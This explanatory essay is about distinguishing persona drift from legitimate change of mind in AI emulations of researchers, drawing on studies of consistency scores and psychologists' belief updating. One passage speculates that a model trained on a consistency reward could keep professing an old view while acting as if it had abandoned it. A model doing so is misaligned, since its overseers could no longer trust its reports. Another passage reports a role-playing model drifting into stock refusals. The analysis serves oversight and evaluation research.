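# Telling persona drift from a legitimate change of mind in an emulated researcher

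## Emulated researchers and the two ways they can change

An emulated researcher, or emulation, is an AI system that reasons and works as a particular real person would. That person, called the original, has published papers, known opinions and work habits that colleagues would recognise. The maker of an emulation starts from an ordinary large language model, not a brain scan. The model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and the maker tries to get it to continue text as the original would.

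The easiest way to emulate a researcher is with a prompt, a description of the person that the model reads before anything else. In *Persistent Personas?*, a study of role-playing models, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) instructed each model to speak from its character's perspective, to offer insights that only the character would have, and to stay in character even if someone asked whether it was an AI. A more thorough method is to train the model further on the person's own papers, emails and reviews, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Long projects also require notes, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). The system writes results and decisions to files and reads them back later. The prompt and weights normally stay the same during a project, but the notes and the running conversation grow,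 giving the emulation experience that the original person never had.

An emulated researcher will change over time, as the original would have in its place. A few months into a project, a real researcher has dropped a hypothesis or two, learned a new method, and perhaps begun to write differently. When an emulation changes in these ways, the change is legitimate if the original would also have made it, or could well have made it, given the same experience. It is persona drift if it moves the emulation away from what the original would think or do given that experience. The two can look identical from outside, since an opinion held in March may be gone by June in either case.

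### Why anyone wants one

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, gave the most ambitious reason in 2025. He was writing about the point at which AI companies hand safety research over to AI systems because their human staff can no longer keep up. Before then, a company has to decide whether it can trust a given system, and deciding properly might take its best people years. Clymer suggested training a model to simulate particular members of the safety team (he named Collin Burns and Ryan Greenblatt as examples), letting the simulated people run thousands of experiments, and seeing what they concluded after the equivalent of several years of work. Under his proposal, if they recommend the handover and more work looks unlikely to change their minds, the company should go ahead, since it already has the answer its real staff would have reached.

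All of this holds only if the simulations are faithful, as Clymer said himself. But the evidence he had in mind was that the simulated researchers had behaved like well-meaning humans from start to finish, which is a weaker standard than behaving like Collin Burns. A system that drifted from Burns into a generic careful researcher over its simulated years would still meet that standard, and the company would get a conclusion that wasn't Burns's.

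Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders and most pessimistic voices, objected in the discussion that followed. He argued that people who cannot tell good arguments about AI alignment from bad ones have no obvious way to train an AI that gives them good ones. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend.) He asked Clymer to imagine Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, in 2020, attached to the view that human-level AI would arrive around 2050. If that view rested on social conformity, how could the foundation get an AI to say so when it trained the AI only on its own writings and its judges preferred reassuring answers?

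Clymer answered by proposing a chain of emulations. The first would be an emulation of Yudkowsky that works faithfully for three months. It would create one that works for six months, which would create one that works for twelve, and so on up to decades. Each emulation would then face conditions only slightly different from those in which its predecessor had proved faithful. Clymer granted that errors could compound, with goals shifting a little or reasoning faltering at each step. He hoped that faithful emulations would watch for this, for instance by running varied copies that would go wrong in different ways and could catch one another's errors.

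Yudkowsky doubted the first step because he thought a model able to play him successfully would already be dangerous. Clymer accepted that this might well happen by default, and called preventing it the main problem left for humans. Another participant objected to the lengthening of the stints. Some work has to happen in sequence, so ten copies with three months each cannot in general do what one person does in six, and only a limited amount of what a copy learns in one stint can be passed to the next. Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably far from the best available. He had offered it to show how safety could survive many handovers, and he expected real development to look different.

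Whoever checks the chain has to certify that each emulation is still Yudkowsky, even though it should have changed. A person who spends six months on a hard problem and ends with exactly the opinions they started with has mostly wasted the time, so the six-month emulation ought to differ from the three-month one. A test that rejected every difference would defeat the purpose of the chain, but without any test, the small errors that worried Clymer would accumulate unnoticed.

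### How long an emulation can work

In late 2026 no AI system does three months of research as a single piece of work. The usual measure of how far they get is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured in the hours a skilled human would need. The time horizon is therefore a measure of difficulty, not of how long an AI can run unattended. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

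*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) published METR's latest results for public models on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found the doubling time robust but the horizons less so. A systematic error in the human timings, as large as the ordinary spread between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Raising a 40-hour horizon by that factor gives 92 hours, less than a fifth of the 500 or so working hours in three months. If the doubling continued at the same rate from 40 hours, the horizon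 would pass 500 hours in about thirteen months, at least for checkable tasks.

Until then, a project of several months is a series of shorter tasks connected by notes. METR cautions that a thousand consecutive one-hour problems do not amount to a thousand-hour task. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Research is mostly like that, so each handoff between tasks is a risk. The emulation starts again from its description and notes, and loses anything the notes omit.

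Results on the measured tasks also overstate how well models would do as emulated safety researchers, who would spend much of their time designing evaluations and weighing arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

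### Evidence that personas fade

Drift already occurs in language models. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, among them HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and six smaller ones from the Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron families. Half the conversations were interviews about the character's life and opinions. In the other half, the user wanted ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day itinerary for Lyon. The researchers cut every conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from the empty start to the end, and asked the model the same test questions after each cut. They also ran everything with no character assigned, to compare the results with the model's default behaviour. A second model scored the answers and agreed substantially with a human rater on a sample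 of 250 items.

Fidelity fell on every measure (knowledge of the character's background, style, and staying in character), and it fell more steeply in the conversations about practical tasks. For example, Gemma 3, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first responded with advice on silence and the smell of blood when asked about staging a massacre for a television show. After 102 rounds, it refused the same question in the stock phrases of an AI assistant.

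That example shows the typical direction of drift. The characters' answers moved back towards the model's default rather than becoming random. The researchers found 41 percent fewer word patterns distinguishing in-character answers from default ones at the end of the conversations than at the start. Context length was not the cause, because even the longest conversations stayed well within every model's context window. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted measurably.

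It is uncertain how much of this carries over to an emulated researcher. These are 2025 models, most of them small, and a one-paragraph description of a cartoon villain gives a model less to stay faithful to than a scientist's collected papers do. On the other hand, research projects consist of long stretches of task work, the condition in which fidelity fell fastest. The more important difference is that an emulated researcher encounters reasons to change every week. Nothing in a hundred rounds of recipes and travel plans gave HAL 9000 a reason to become a different character, so the experimenters could count any change as a loss of fidelity.

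### Three questions about a changed emulation

Someone who finds that an emulation has changed after three months can ask whether it is the same as before, whether it is what the original researcher would be now, and whether it is right. People often confuse these questions, but the answers can differ. The first needs only a record of the starting point. The answer to the second determines whether the change is drift or legitimate, and it is hard to reach because it requires a judgement about how the original would have changed over three months they never lived through.

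Knowing that an emulation's view is correct doesn't tell us whether it is faithful to the original or whether it has drifted. The original may be mistaken and stubborn, in which case a faithful emulation will be too. In Yudkowsky's example of the foundation, a perfect emulation of people who cannot see the flaw in their own view is no better at seeing it than they are. Drift can also look like improvement. In the study of fictional characters, models playing a part were generally worse at following instructions than the same models playing no one. In the interview conversations, as the part wore off, their general answers got better and they refused more harmful requests. An overseer who tracked only the quality of the work would have welcomed the drift.

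Asking what the original would think now requires some way to say how far a belief should move. The standard tool treats a belief as a probability, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and revises it by Bayes's rule. Take an invented researcher, Ines; all the figures are illustrations. She gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that lie detectors built for one AI model generally work on its successor. She tests one, and it fails. Beforehand she would have put the chance of such a failure at 0.2 if the claim were true, since single tests do go wrong, and at 0.8 if it were false. The rule is to multiply each possibility by the chance it gave to what happened, then see what share of the total belongs to the claim:

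- claim true: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
- claim false: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
- new probability of the claim: 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24) ≈ 0.37

A colleague starts from the same 0.7 but thinks that new detectors fail half the time for trivial reasons even when the claim is true, so the same calculation lowers his estimate only to 0.59. Neither he nor Ines has made a mistake; they read the evidence differently. An emulation of Ines that settled on 0.59 would have reasoned soundly, but not the way she does.

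Now suppose Ines finds corrupted data in her test. A test on corrupted data would have failed whether or not the claim was true, so the two chances are equal and cancel, and her confidence should return to 0.7. Her emulation has seen the same results, and there are four cases to consider for it, covering both the sound test and the corrupted one.

| | Corrupted test: Ines would stay at 0.7 | Sound test: Ines would move to 0.37 |
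|---|---|---|
| **Emulation stays at 0.7** | Faithful persistence | Failure to learn |
| **Emulation moves to 0.37** | Drift | Faithful revision |

The emulation gives the same answer, 0.37, whether it has drifted or faithfully revised its view. Nobody can tell from the answer alone which has happened, because the two cases differ only in what Ines would have done.

Real cases come in degrees. An emulation that dropped to 0.05 after the sound test would have moved in the right direction but much too far. The useful quantity is therefore the fidelity gap, the distance between the emulation's present answer and the answer the original would give now. In this example, the gap is 0.32. A gap can also open when the emulation's answer stays the same but the original's would have changed, which is failure to learn. Overseers are most likely to miss this case because nothing has happened to draw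 their attention. The common automatic check, a consistency score, compares an emulation's later answers with its starting description or its earlier answers, so failure to learn gets a perfect score and faithful revision is penalised as heavily as drift.

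## Why consistency scores penalize learning

Consistency scores are typically used to check simulated people in a single conversation, such as a patient with whom a therapy chatbot can practise. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) addresses a common failure in which a model playing a depressed patient turns cheerful after one exchange. Simulated students fail in a similar way, because a teaching model can easily talk them into whichever learning style is easiest to teach. These changes are so obviously absurd that comparing the later lines with the opening description is enough to catch them, without asking what a real person would have done. In a research project of several months, the same comparison goes wrong because of how the scores work.

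### How the scores work

Abdulhai and colleagues define three scores. Each relies on a judge, a second language model that reads two pieces of text and returns 1 if they are consistent and 0 if not.

Prompt-to-line consistency compares everything the simulated person utters with the prompt that describes the person. With P for the prompt, r_t for the line at turn t, T for the number of lines and J for the judge's verdict, the score is

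(1/T) × the sum of J(P, r_t) over all T lines,

which is the share of lines that fit the opening description.

Line-to-line consistency leaves the prompt out. The judge compares each line with every earlier line, and only the worst verdict counts:

(1/(T − 1)) × the sum, over lines 2 to T, of the lowest J(r_i, r_t) for any earlier line i.

A line that contradicts a single earlier line therefore scores 0, however well it fits the rest.

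To score question-and-answer consistency, a model writes questions about the prompt, such as how comfortable the patient feels in crowds, and answers them from the prompt. After each turn, it answers them again from the conversation so far. The score is the share of these later answers, across all questions and turns, that match the original answers.

Suppose an emulated researcher makes 100 statements about one hypothesis. It holds the view in its prompt for the first 40, then a decisive experiment changes its mind. Its prompt-to-line score is 40/100, or 0.40. Its line-to-line score is 39/99, about 0.39, because each of the last 60 statements contradicts the first 40. Statements of the new view keep counting as inconsistent, no matter how long the emulation holds it or how good its reasons were. If the same experiment had come after the 80th statement, both scores would have been about 0.80,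 twice as high, because the emulation learned later.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, measure drift without a judge. Before a conversation begins, they ask the simulated person what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress or uncertainty, and what motivates it at this stage of its life. They repeat the questions during the conversation, in a separate copy so that the questions don't influence what follows. A program then turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The drift at turn t is

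1 − cos(E(A_0), E(A_t)),

where A_0 is the answer from before the conversation, A_t is the answer at turn t, and E is the embedding. Two answers that point the same way have a drift of 0, and the maximum is 2. To get one figure for a whole conversation, Luo and Laban take the area under the curve of drift against turns, which amounts to adding the drift up turn by turn.

Summing the distance over turns again penalizes an early change more than a late one. If the emulated researcher's answer shifts once and permanently, a shift after turn 40 of 100 produces three times the total drift of the same shift after turn 80. The distance also has no direction, so a move towards the real person's present view counts as much as an equal move away from it. Luo and Laban state the assumption that makes their measure reasonable, which is that the questions concern stable attributes and do not depend on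 the topic of conversation. They tested the measure on conversations of at most 20 utterances, and few people revise their values in that time. A scientist's motives are much less certain to last through months of disappointing results, and those results should change her opinion of the hypothesis under test.

Measures of this kind are common even when the aim is to reproduce particular people. *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 122 papers on role-playing agents from 2021 to 2024. It distinguishes internal consistency, which is agreement between an agent's behaviour and its assigned traits, from external alignment, which is agreement with real human behaviour or another outside standard. In papers that aimed to simulate specific individuals or groups, the three most common kinds of task measure were psychological tests, performance and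 internal consistency, and did not include external alignment.

### What the emulation's movement consists of

The problem can be written as one line of arithmetic. Let M be the emulation's answer to some question, expressed as a number, and O the original's answer to the same question. The subscript 0 marks the start of the project and t marks the present. Then

M_t − M_0 = (M_t − O_t) + (O_t − O_0) + (O_0 − M_0).

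A consistency score penalises the emulation's movement since the start, M_t − M_0, which equals (M_t − O_t) + (O_t − O_0) + (O_0 − M_0). This holds for any numbers because O_t and O_0 cancel. The first term in the sum is today's signed fidelity gap, the second is what the original learned, and the third is the error the emulation started with.

A perfect emulation has M equal to O at both times, so the first and last brackets are zero and its movement is O_t − O_0. The score therefore deducts exactly the amount that the original learned. An emulation gets full marks only if M_t equals M_0, so it must not learn even when the original did.

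In another example with invented figures, Ines gives a probability of 0.70 to the claim that a certain training method makes models more honest. She drops to 0.30 after her experiment finds no effect (a null result). Emulations A and B of her both start at 0.68 because of a slight copying error. After the null result, A falls to 0.33 and B stays at 0.68. Emulation C faces a different question, on which Ines starts at 0.70 and has seen no evidence that would change her mind, but C still goes from 0.68 to 0.33. In the table, stability is 1 minus the size of the emulation's change in probability, and closeness is 1 minus the size of the fidelity gap.

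| Emulation | Ines | Emulation's answer | Stability | Closeness to Ines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 → 0.30 | 0.68 → 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.70 → 0.30 | 0.68 → 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.68 → 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Stability gives the faithful emulation and the drifting one the same mark and ranks the one that ignored the experiment above both. The identity shows what is going on underneath. A's movement of −0.35 is 0.03 − 0.40 + 0.02, nearly all of it Ines's own learning. C's movement is also −0.35, but here the sum is −0.37 + 0 + 0.02, nearly all of it fidelity gap. B's movement of zero is 0.38 − 0.40 + 0.02, so a large fidelity gap has cancelled what Ines learned and left nothing for the score to register. (A's own gap of 0.03 is small enough to be retest noise, the difference between two answers to the same question when nothing relevant has changed.)

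Averaging the two measures gives 0.81 for both A and B, so the combined score does not distinguish an emulation that learned what Ines learned from one that learned nothing.

### When the score becomes the target

A misleading score does more harm when models are trained on it than when people only read it. Abdulhai and colleagues used their prompt-to-line consistency score as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The score rose by 58.5 percent in open-ended conversation, 20.6 percent for simulated students and 37.6 percent for simulated patients, compared with the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The gains held up in longer conversations, and human raters confirmed them.

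But the raters were also judging consistency, so their agreement is no evidence that the simulated people had become more like real ones. In the patient simulations, consistency meant that the patient's account stayed stable through the conversation. A patient who slowly improved because the therapist helped would lose marks, just like one whose depression vanished after one line. The researchers call their approach a "narrow and static interpretation of identity", note that real people change their minds, and acknowledge that it may penalise justified shifts in tone or perspective.

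With an emulated researcher, the same reward would push towards emulation B, because every statement that took the null result seriously would lose marks and every restatement of the old view would earn them. Since the judge reads only the lines it scores, a model could also learn to keep professing the old view while choosing experiments as if it had given it up. This is speculation, as nobody in the study simulated research, but an overseer who trained on the score could not detect this behaviour from the score.

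Prompting takes fewer resources than training, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several prompting methods. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms telling a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, the same four models rated the latest stretch of conversation on 18 items from a clinical questionnaire, without seeing the description of the student. The total score could range from 0 to 54.

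Without any intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 at the first check to 7.6 at the last. Talking about homework for a few minutes doesn't cure ADHD, so this fall is plainly drift, and it occurred in models much newer than those in the study of fictional characters. The researchers tried to stop it in five ways:

- repeating the full persona description after the second, fourth and sixth checks
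- repeating only a two-sentence reminder to stay in character, on the same schedule
- repeating the full description, but only when the rating had moved by more than about four points from the first check
- repeating the short reminder under that same condition
- having a separate monitor model write a tailored correction under that condition, after comparing the current rating on each item with the rating at the first check

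All five methods slowed the decline without stopping it. Repeating the full description reduced the rate of decline by 35 to 38 percent, the short reminder by 22 to 27 percent, and the tailored corrections by 87 percent. Even with tailored corrections, the average rating fell from 26.6 to 18.9. Waiting for signs of drift before intervening worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule.

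Leins and colleagues caution that "stability is not validity" when interpreting the 87 percent. The corrections targeted the model's own behaviour at the first check, so if it had played the student badly then, they would have preserved the bad performance. The same 18 items guided the corrections and measured their success, so the instructions may have taught the model to satisfy the questionnaire without making it any better at playing the student.

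For an emulated researcher, the target itself would be out of date. Ines's description from the first day gives her belief in the claim about the training method as 0.70. By June, emulation A's notes record a null result and a belief of 0.33. Repeating the description tells A again that it gives the claim 0.70, and if A follows the description over its notes, it turns into B while the stability chart improves. The tailored version would probably be worse, because a monitor comparing A's answers with those from the first week would find a target of 0.68 and a current value of 0.33, and would instruct A to sound more confident. Leins and colleagues didn't test a persona with reasons to change, so the size of the effect is unknown. But all five methods pull the model back to how it started, whatever moved it away, and there is no reason to expect a method that is good at undoing drift to leave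 learning intact.

Some remedies for drift avoid penalizing learning because they remove a cause of drift and leave the beliefs alone. When two language models talk to each other, a standard transcript can mislabel who said what from one speaker's point of view, and that speaker may start to talk like its partner. Luo and Laban relabelled the history so that each model saw its own lines as its own and the other's as a partner's, without changing the content. Human annotators found a speaker slipping into its partner's role in 82 percent of sampled conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini before the change, and in none afterwards. Drift in the models' answers to three questions also fell, though only modestly. An emulated researcher who works with other AI agents could have its transcript relabelled this way and still be free to change its mind about a hypothesis.

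### What the scores are good for

Consistency scores have practical advantages. Abdulhai and colleagues needed no human annotation to compute theirs during training, and on average their judge agreed with human raters more often than the raters agreed with one another. However, it matched the humans only about half the time on question-and-answer consistency in casual conversation. The scores also require nothing from the original researcher, who may be busy, unwilling to help, or dead. An overseer with the prompt and the transcript can compute them for every line of a long project.

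Consistency scores are also the right measure for anything that cannot change. If the original's answer is fixed, O_t − O_0 is zero, and the emulation's movement equals the change in its fidelity gap. Ines's doctoral supervisor, the papers she published before the project and the city where she grew up are all fixed. An emulation that names a different supervisor in week nine has made a mistake, because no experimental result could justify the change. Much of the project's own record is fixed too. If a run on 4 May returned a null result, the emulation should still report that in July, although what Ines concludes from it may be different by then.

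This suggests splitting the opening description into fixed facts and opinions. An overseer can repeat the fixed facts as often as necessary and score the emulation against them, while leaving the opinions out of both. A researcher's values and motives are harder to classify because they change, but slowly. For these and for opinions, a falling score is still a useful sign that something has changed and that someone should investigate. The score gives no such sign for emulation B.

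### Allowing change that has a trigger

An obvious fix is to penalise only change that happens for no reason. *EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to fiction. Its system takes the characters and setting from some point in a classic novel and has language models continue the story for up to 20 scenes, updating each character's written profile as it goes. A judge model then scores the result. Under one criterion, value stability, a character's core values must not change suddenly "without a significant plot trigger". Another requires a triggering event in the scene for every addition to a profile. The system also keeps a separate file of weak signals, so a character's mood can change within a scene, but a personality trait changes only after enough evidence has built up.

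This improves on the plain scores. The patient who recovers after one exchange would fail, while one who recovers gradually, for reasons that appear in the conversation, could pass. Emulation A would also pass, since a null result is a valid trigger.

But C can pass too, because a research project supplies possible triggers every week, such as a failed replication, a reviewer's objection or a new preprint. Suppose a rival group published a paper against the claim a few days before C's drop. Ines would have read the paper and discounted it because she distrusts the group's method, but C cites it. A judge looking for a trigger finds a relevant one that came at the right time, and accepts the change. B also passes, since it made no change that needs explaining, so all three emulations pass a test that was meant to separate them.

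Capable models make this worse, because they are good at giving reasons. When asked why it changed its mind, C can give an account that fits its notes whether or not the account is true. Zong and colleagues' results give some indication of how easily a strong model meets the criterion. On their measure of whether characters act on their motives, which includes value stability, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 99 out of 100, with another Claude model as the judge. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters averaged about 14. The measure clearly separates good role-players from bad ones, but anyone emulating a researcher would use a strong model, and strong models seldom leave a change unexplained.

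This may not matter for fiction. Zong and colleagues say they now aim for a grounded, developing world rather than a reproduction of the original book. One of their 57 books is *Pride and Prejudice*, in which Elizabeth Bennet refuses to marry Mr Collins although her family will lose its home when her father dies. In a continuation, a frightening scene about money might lead her to reconsider over several chapters. The change would be gradual and have a significant trigger, and it could make a good story. But Elizabeth would have taken on the character of her friend Charlotte Lucas, who accepts Mr Collins for much the same reasons.

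A stricter version of the repair makes the system examine its reasons before it changes. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) describes a design in which the system must look for evidence both for and against a proposed change and consider other explanations, such as a change only in the situation or a relationship. If the existing beliefs and the situation explain the behaviour well enough, the beliefs stay as they are. If several explanations remain plausible, the system records what to watch for and waits. BeliefShift, another evaluation, also links changes of belief to evidence. Rules like these should stop many of the changes that an emulation would otherwise make first and justify afterwards, but a system that keeps its beliefs by default will change too slowly when it emulates someone who changes their mind quickly.

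They also don't specify how far the belief should move. If an emulation of Ines moved to her colleague's 0.59 after the failed lie-detector test, it would have a trigger and supporting evidence, and it would have considered the alternatives fairly. An overseer could tell that 0.59 was wrong for Ines only by knowing how she changes her mind.

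## How real researchers change their minds, and which standard follows

Psychology has unusually good evidence on how individual researchers change their minds. In the 2010s, large groups of laboratories announced that they would repeat well-known experiments with thousands of participants, and published the results a year or more later. This delay made it possible to ask psychologists for their opinions before the results came out and again afterward, as McDiarmid (2021) did in his doctoral dissertation at the University of Alabama, *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*.

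### Before and after a replication

In the first round, 1,820 psychologists, from graduate students to professors, each read short summaries of three published experiments. For each experiment, they estimated how large the effect really was and how likely it was to be more than trivial. McDiarmid counted an effect as trivial if its d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, was below 0.1. A random subset of the psychologists also read the plan for the coming replication and forecast how they would answer after each of six possible results, from a slight effect in the wrong direction to an enormous one in the right direction.

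Twelve to eighteen months later, the psychologists read a summary of the actual replication and gave their estimates again, without a reminder of their earlier answers. After dropouts and exclusions, McDiarmid had 1,096 people. He estimated what each of them had predicted for the actual result by interpolating between their predictions for the two nearest of the six imagined results.

He also calculated where a perfect Bayesian reasoner would have ended up, starting from each person's own beliefs and trusting the replication completely. In his example, someone's best guess for d is 0.25, and they are 85 percent sure that it exceeds 0.1. If their belief follows a bell curve, its standard deviation must be about 0.145. The replication finds a d of 0.05, with a standard error (its margin of uncertainty) of 0.05. The reasoner weights each estimate by 1 divided by its spread squared, which is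 about 48 for the person's belief and 400 for the replication. The replication gets 89 percent of the weight, so the combined estimate of d drops to 0.07, and the probability that the effect exceeds 0.1 drops from 85 percent to 27 percent.

The averages below are probabilities, in percent, that an effect was more than trivial. McDiarmid separated the judgements that the Bayesian calculation showed should have fallen from those that should have risen.

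| | Before | After | Own forecast | Bayesian who trusts the replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should have fallen (1,285 judgements) | 63 | 28 | 31 | 5 |
| Should have risen (898 judgements) | 68 | 80 | 70 | 97 |

The psychologists changed their beliefs in the right direction both times, and by a lot when the news was bad, but by much less than a Bayesian would have.

McDiarmid found that people changed their confidence more than they had forecast, by about 3 points when it should have fallen and by more than 10 when it should have risen. He had expected them to change it less than forecast. The journal article from the same project reports that psychologists moved as much as they had predicted, and the press notice about it, UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021), describes them as good at predicting their own changes. The accounts agree that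 people did not fall short of their forecasts, and 3 points in 100 is hardly a difference. For rising confidence, though, "as much as predicted" overstates how accurate the forecasts were. Going by the averages in the table, people forecast 32 points of the 35-point fall but only 2 points of the 12-point rise. These figures are approximate because only part of the sample made forecasts, while the other averages appear to cover everyone. Some of the shortfall may come from drawing a straight line between two forecasts, which will lie below the true curve if confidence climbs steeply with the first good results and then levels off.

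The calculation that gives 5 assumes complete trust that the replication tested the same effect as the original experiment. McDiarmid points out that psychologists could reasonably doubt this, so the evidence doesn't require everyone to end at 5. Suppose someone would go to 5 if the test was fair and stay at 63 if it was not. If they still put the chance of a fair test at 60 percent after seeing the result, they should end at 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 63, which is about 28. These figures are illustrative, but the result matches the real average, and 60 percent isn't an absurd amount of trust.

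Doubts of this kind cannot explain the whole gap, and most of the psychologists probably did underreact. In the roughly 640 cases where a psychologist had rated the replication as high quality and only trivially different in context from the original, McDiarmid found that confidence fell to 17, while the Bayesian calculation gave 4. He also checked his assumption about the shape of people's beliefs, and found that the psychologists' starting curves would have to be about 2.75 times narrower for their movement to look sufficient.

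### Three standards for an emulation

Suppose an overseer has an emulation of one of these psychologists, whose own numbers match the averages. The psychologist rates an effect at 63 before a failed replication, predicts that a failure would lower her rating to 31, and actually lowers it to 28. Her emulation reads the same replication and ends up at 5. Whether the emulation has drifted depends on what it was supposed to match.

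If the emulation should change its mind as the original researcher does, it has drifted by 23 points. This conduct standard is the one that fits the ordinary meaning of emulating somebody and the definition of persona drift used so far. The gap matters in practice because an emulation that chooses experiments based on its belief of 5 will abandon lines of work that the researcher would have continued for another year.

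If the emulation should move as the original says they would, it has drifted by 26 points. This forecast standard has a practical advantage, since an overseer can collect conditional forecasts before the project begins, when nobody knows the result. It also lets the original influence how the emulation should respond. People sometimes know that they become more stubborn when a particular rival criticises them, and would rather have an emulation that doesn't. But people can be wrong about how they will change their minds, and McDiarmid's table contains a case where the forecast was poor. An emulation that rose to 80 after a successful replication would have matched the psychologists, but would be 10 points too high under a strict forecast standard.

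If the emulation should move as the evidence warrants, it is right to be at 5 and the real psychologist is wrong. Anyone can apply this evidence standard without consulting her, once they have decided how far to trust the replication. But the Bayesian calculation uses only her starting belief, so two psychologists who both began at 63 with equally wide curves would have to end in the same place, even if one of them has spent twenty years finding reasons to distrust large replications. If the standard were applied to every question for several months, emulations of different people would gradually lose their differences until only their starting opinions distinguished them.

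The conduct standard is the right one for deciding whether an emulation is still the person. Under that standard, a forecast is evidence about conduct, often the best available in advance, but it deserves less weight where people are known to misjudge themselves. The evidence standard tests whether the emulation is right, and an overseer who also wants to know that should record the answer separately. An emulation on 5 may be a better guide to the effect than the psychologist it came from, and the overseer may well decide to act on its opinion, but should not do so on the ground that the opinion is hers.

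The emulation on 5 could still be faithful, because the original may not have matched the averages as assumed so far. McDiarmid's psychologists varied widely. The standard deviation of their answers after a failed replication was 25 points, so 5 lies less than one standard deviation below the average of 28, and a fair number of them probably ended there. An emulation of one of those people that settled on 28 would have drifted towards the typical psychologist, and a comparison with published averages would not have revealed it.

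### How much researchers differ

McDiarmid tested which psychologists changed their beliefs more. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire for intellectual humility moved slightly more. Self-rated expertise in confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, made no difference. People who cared more about a finding lost more confidence in it when it failed to replicate, but chiefly because they had started with more. Among people who started at the same level, those who cared more dropped slightly less. An overseer could not use these results to predict how far one person will move from their general character. The differences lie elsewhere, and two surveys by van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023), in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, suggest where.

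Psychology researchers answered a small puzzle, 505 of them in 2014 and 1,334 in 2022. In the puzzle, they start by giving a theory a 50 percent chance of being right. Four experiments test it, and some number of them produce a statistically significant result. The researchers then had to say how likely they now thought the theory was. In the 2022 version, they knew that each experiment had a 50 percent chance of a significant result if the theory was true and a 5 percent chance if it was false.

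Suppose two of the four experiments succeed. If the theory is true, each experiment has an even chance of success, so two failures out of four are the average result. Any particular pattern of two successes and two failures then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0625. If the theory is false, the probability is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.0023. The pattern is about 28 times likelier if the theory is true, so by Bayes's rule someone who began with 50 percent confidence in the theory should now have about 97 percent.

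Van den Akker and colleagues compared people's answers with this calculation and with three cruder rules. Majority counting treats the theory as true if more than half the experiments succeed and as false if fewer than half do. Proportional counting sets belief equal to the share of successes. Averaging takes the midpoint between that share and the starting belief of 50 percent.

| Significant results out of four | Bayes's rule | Majority counting | Proportional counting | Averaging | Mean answer in 2022 |
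|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 24 |
| 1 | 59 | 0 | 25 | 38 | 34 |
| 2 | 97 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 47 |
| 3 | over 99 | 100 | 75 | 63 | 61 |
| 4 | over 99 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 71 |

The mean answers track the averaging rule closely, but most individual psychologists don't recognisably average. When van den Akker and colleagues classified the 2022 respondents individually and accepted only clear matches, 22 percent were averagers, 3 percent counted proportionally, 2 percent went by the majority and 2 percent followed Bayes's rule. Another 47 percent fitted no rule clearly. The remaining 25 percent reported belief that fell at some point as the number of successes rose. The 2014 survey gave similar results, except that more respondents counted proportionally.

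The puzzles gave little detail, and 39 percent of the 2022 respondents wanted more information. Over a third also allowed for the possibility that the imaginary researcher had massaged the data to get a significant result, and so believed the theory less. That is sensible, but the Bayesian column leaves it out, so the 2 percent probably understates how many psychologists can reason well about evidence. The figure still matters for anyone describing a researcher's update rule, the habitual way they revise their beliefs given new evidence, in an emulation's prompt. Telling the model to update like a good Bayesian would describe almost nobody who took part. For about half of researchers, no one-line rule is enough, and the prompt or training data has to show worked examples of the person changing their mind.

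In both sets of data, people also changed their minds less than the calculation required. Psychologists lowered their beliefs too little after failed replications, and in the puzzles they stayed at 47 when the calculation gave 97. Their beliefs stayed moderate whichever way the evidence pointed. A capable language model knows Bayes's rule, so an emulation that slips out of character and applies it will tend to become more extreme than the researcher it emulates, and an overseer who admires decisiveness will think it learns fast.

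### The same data, different minds

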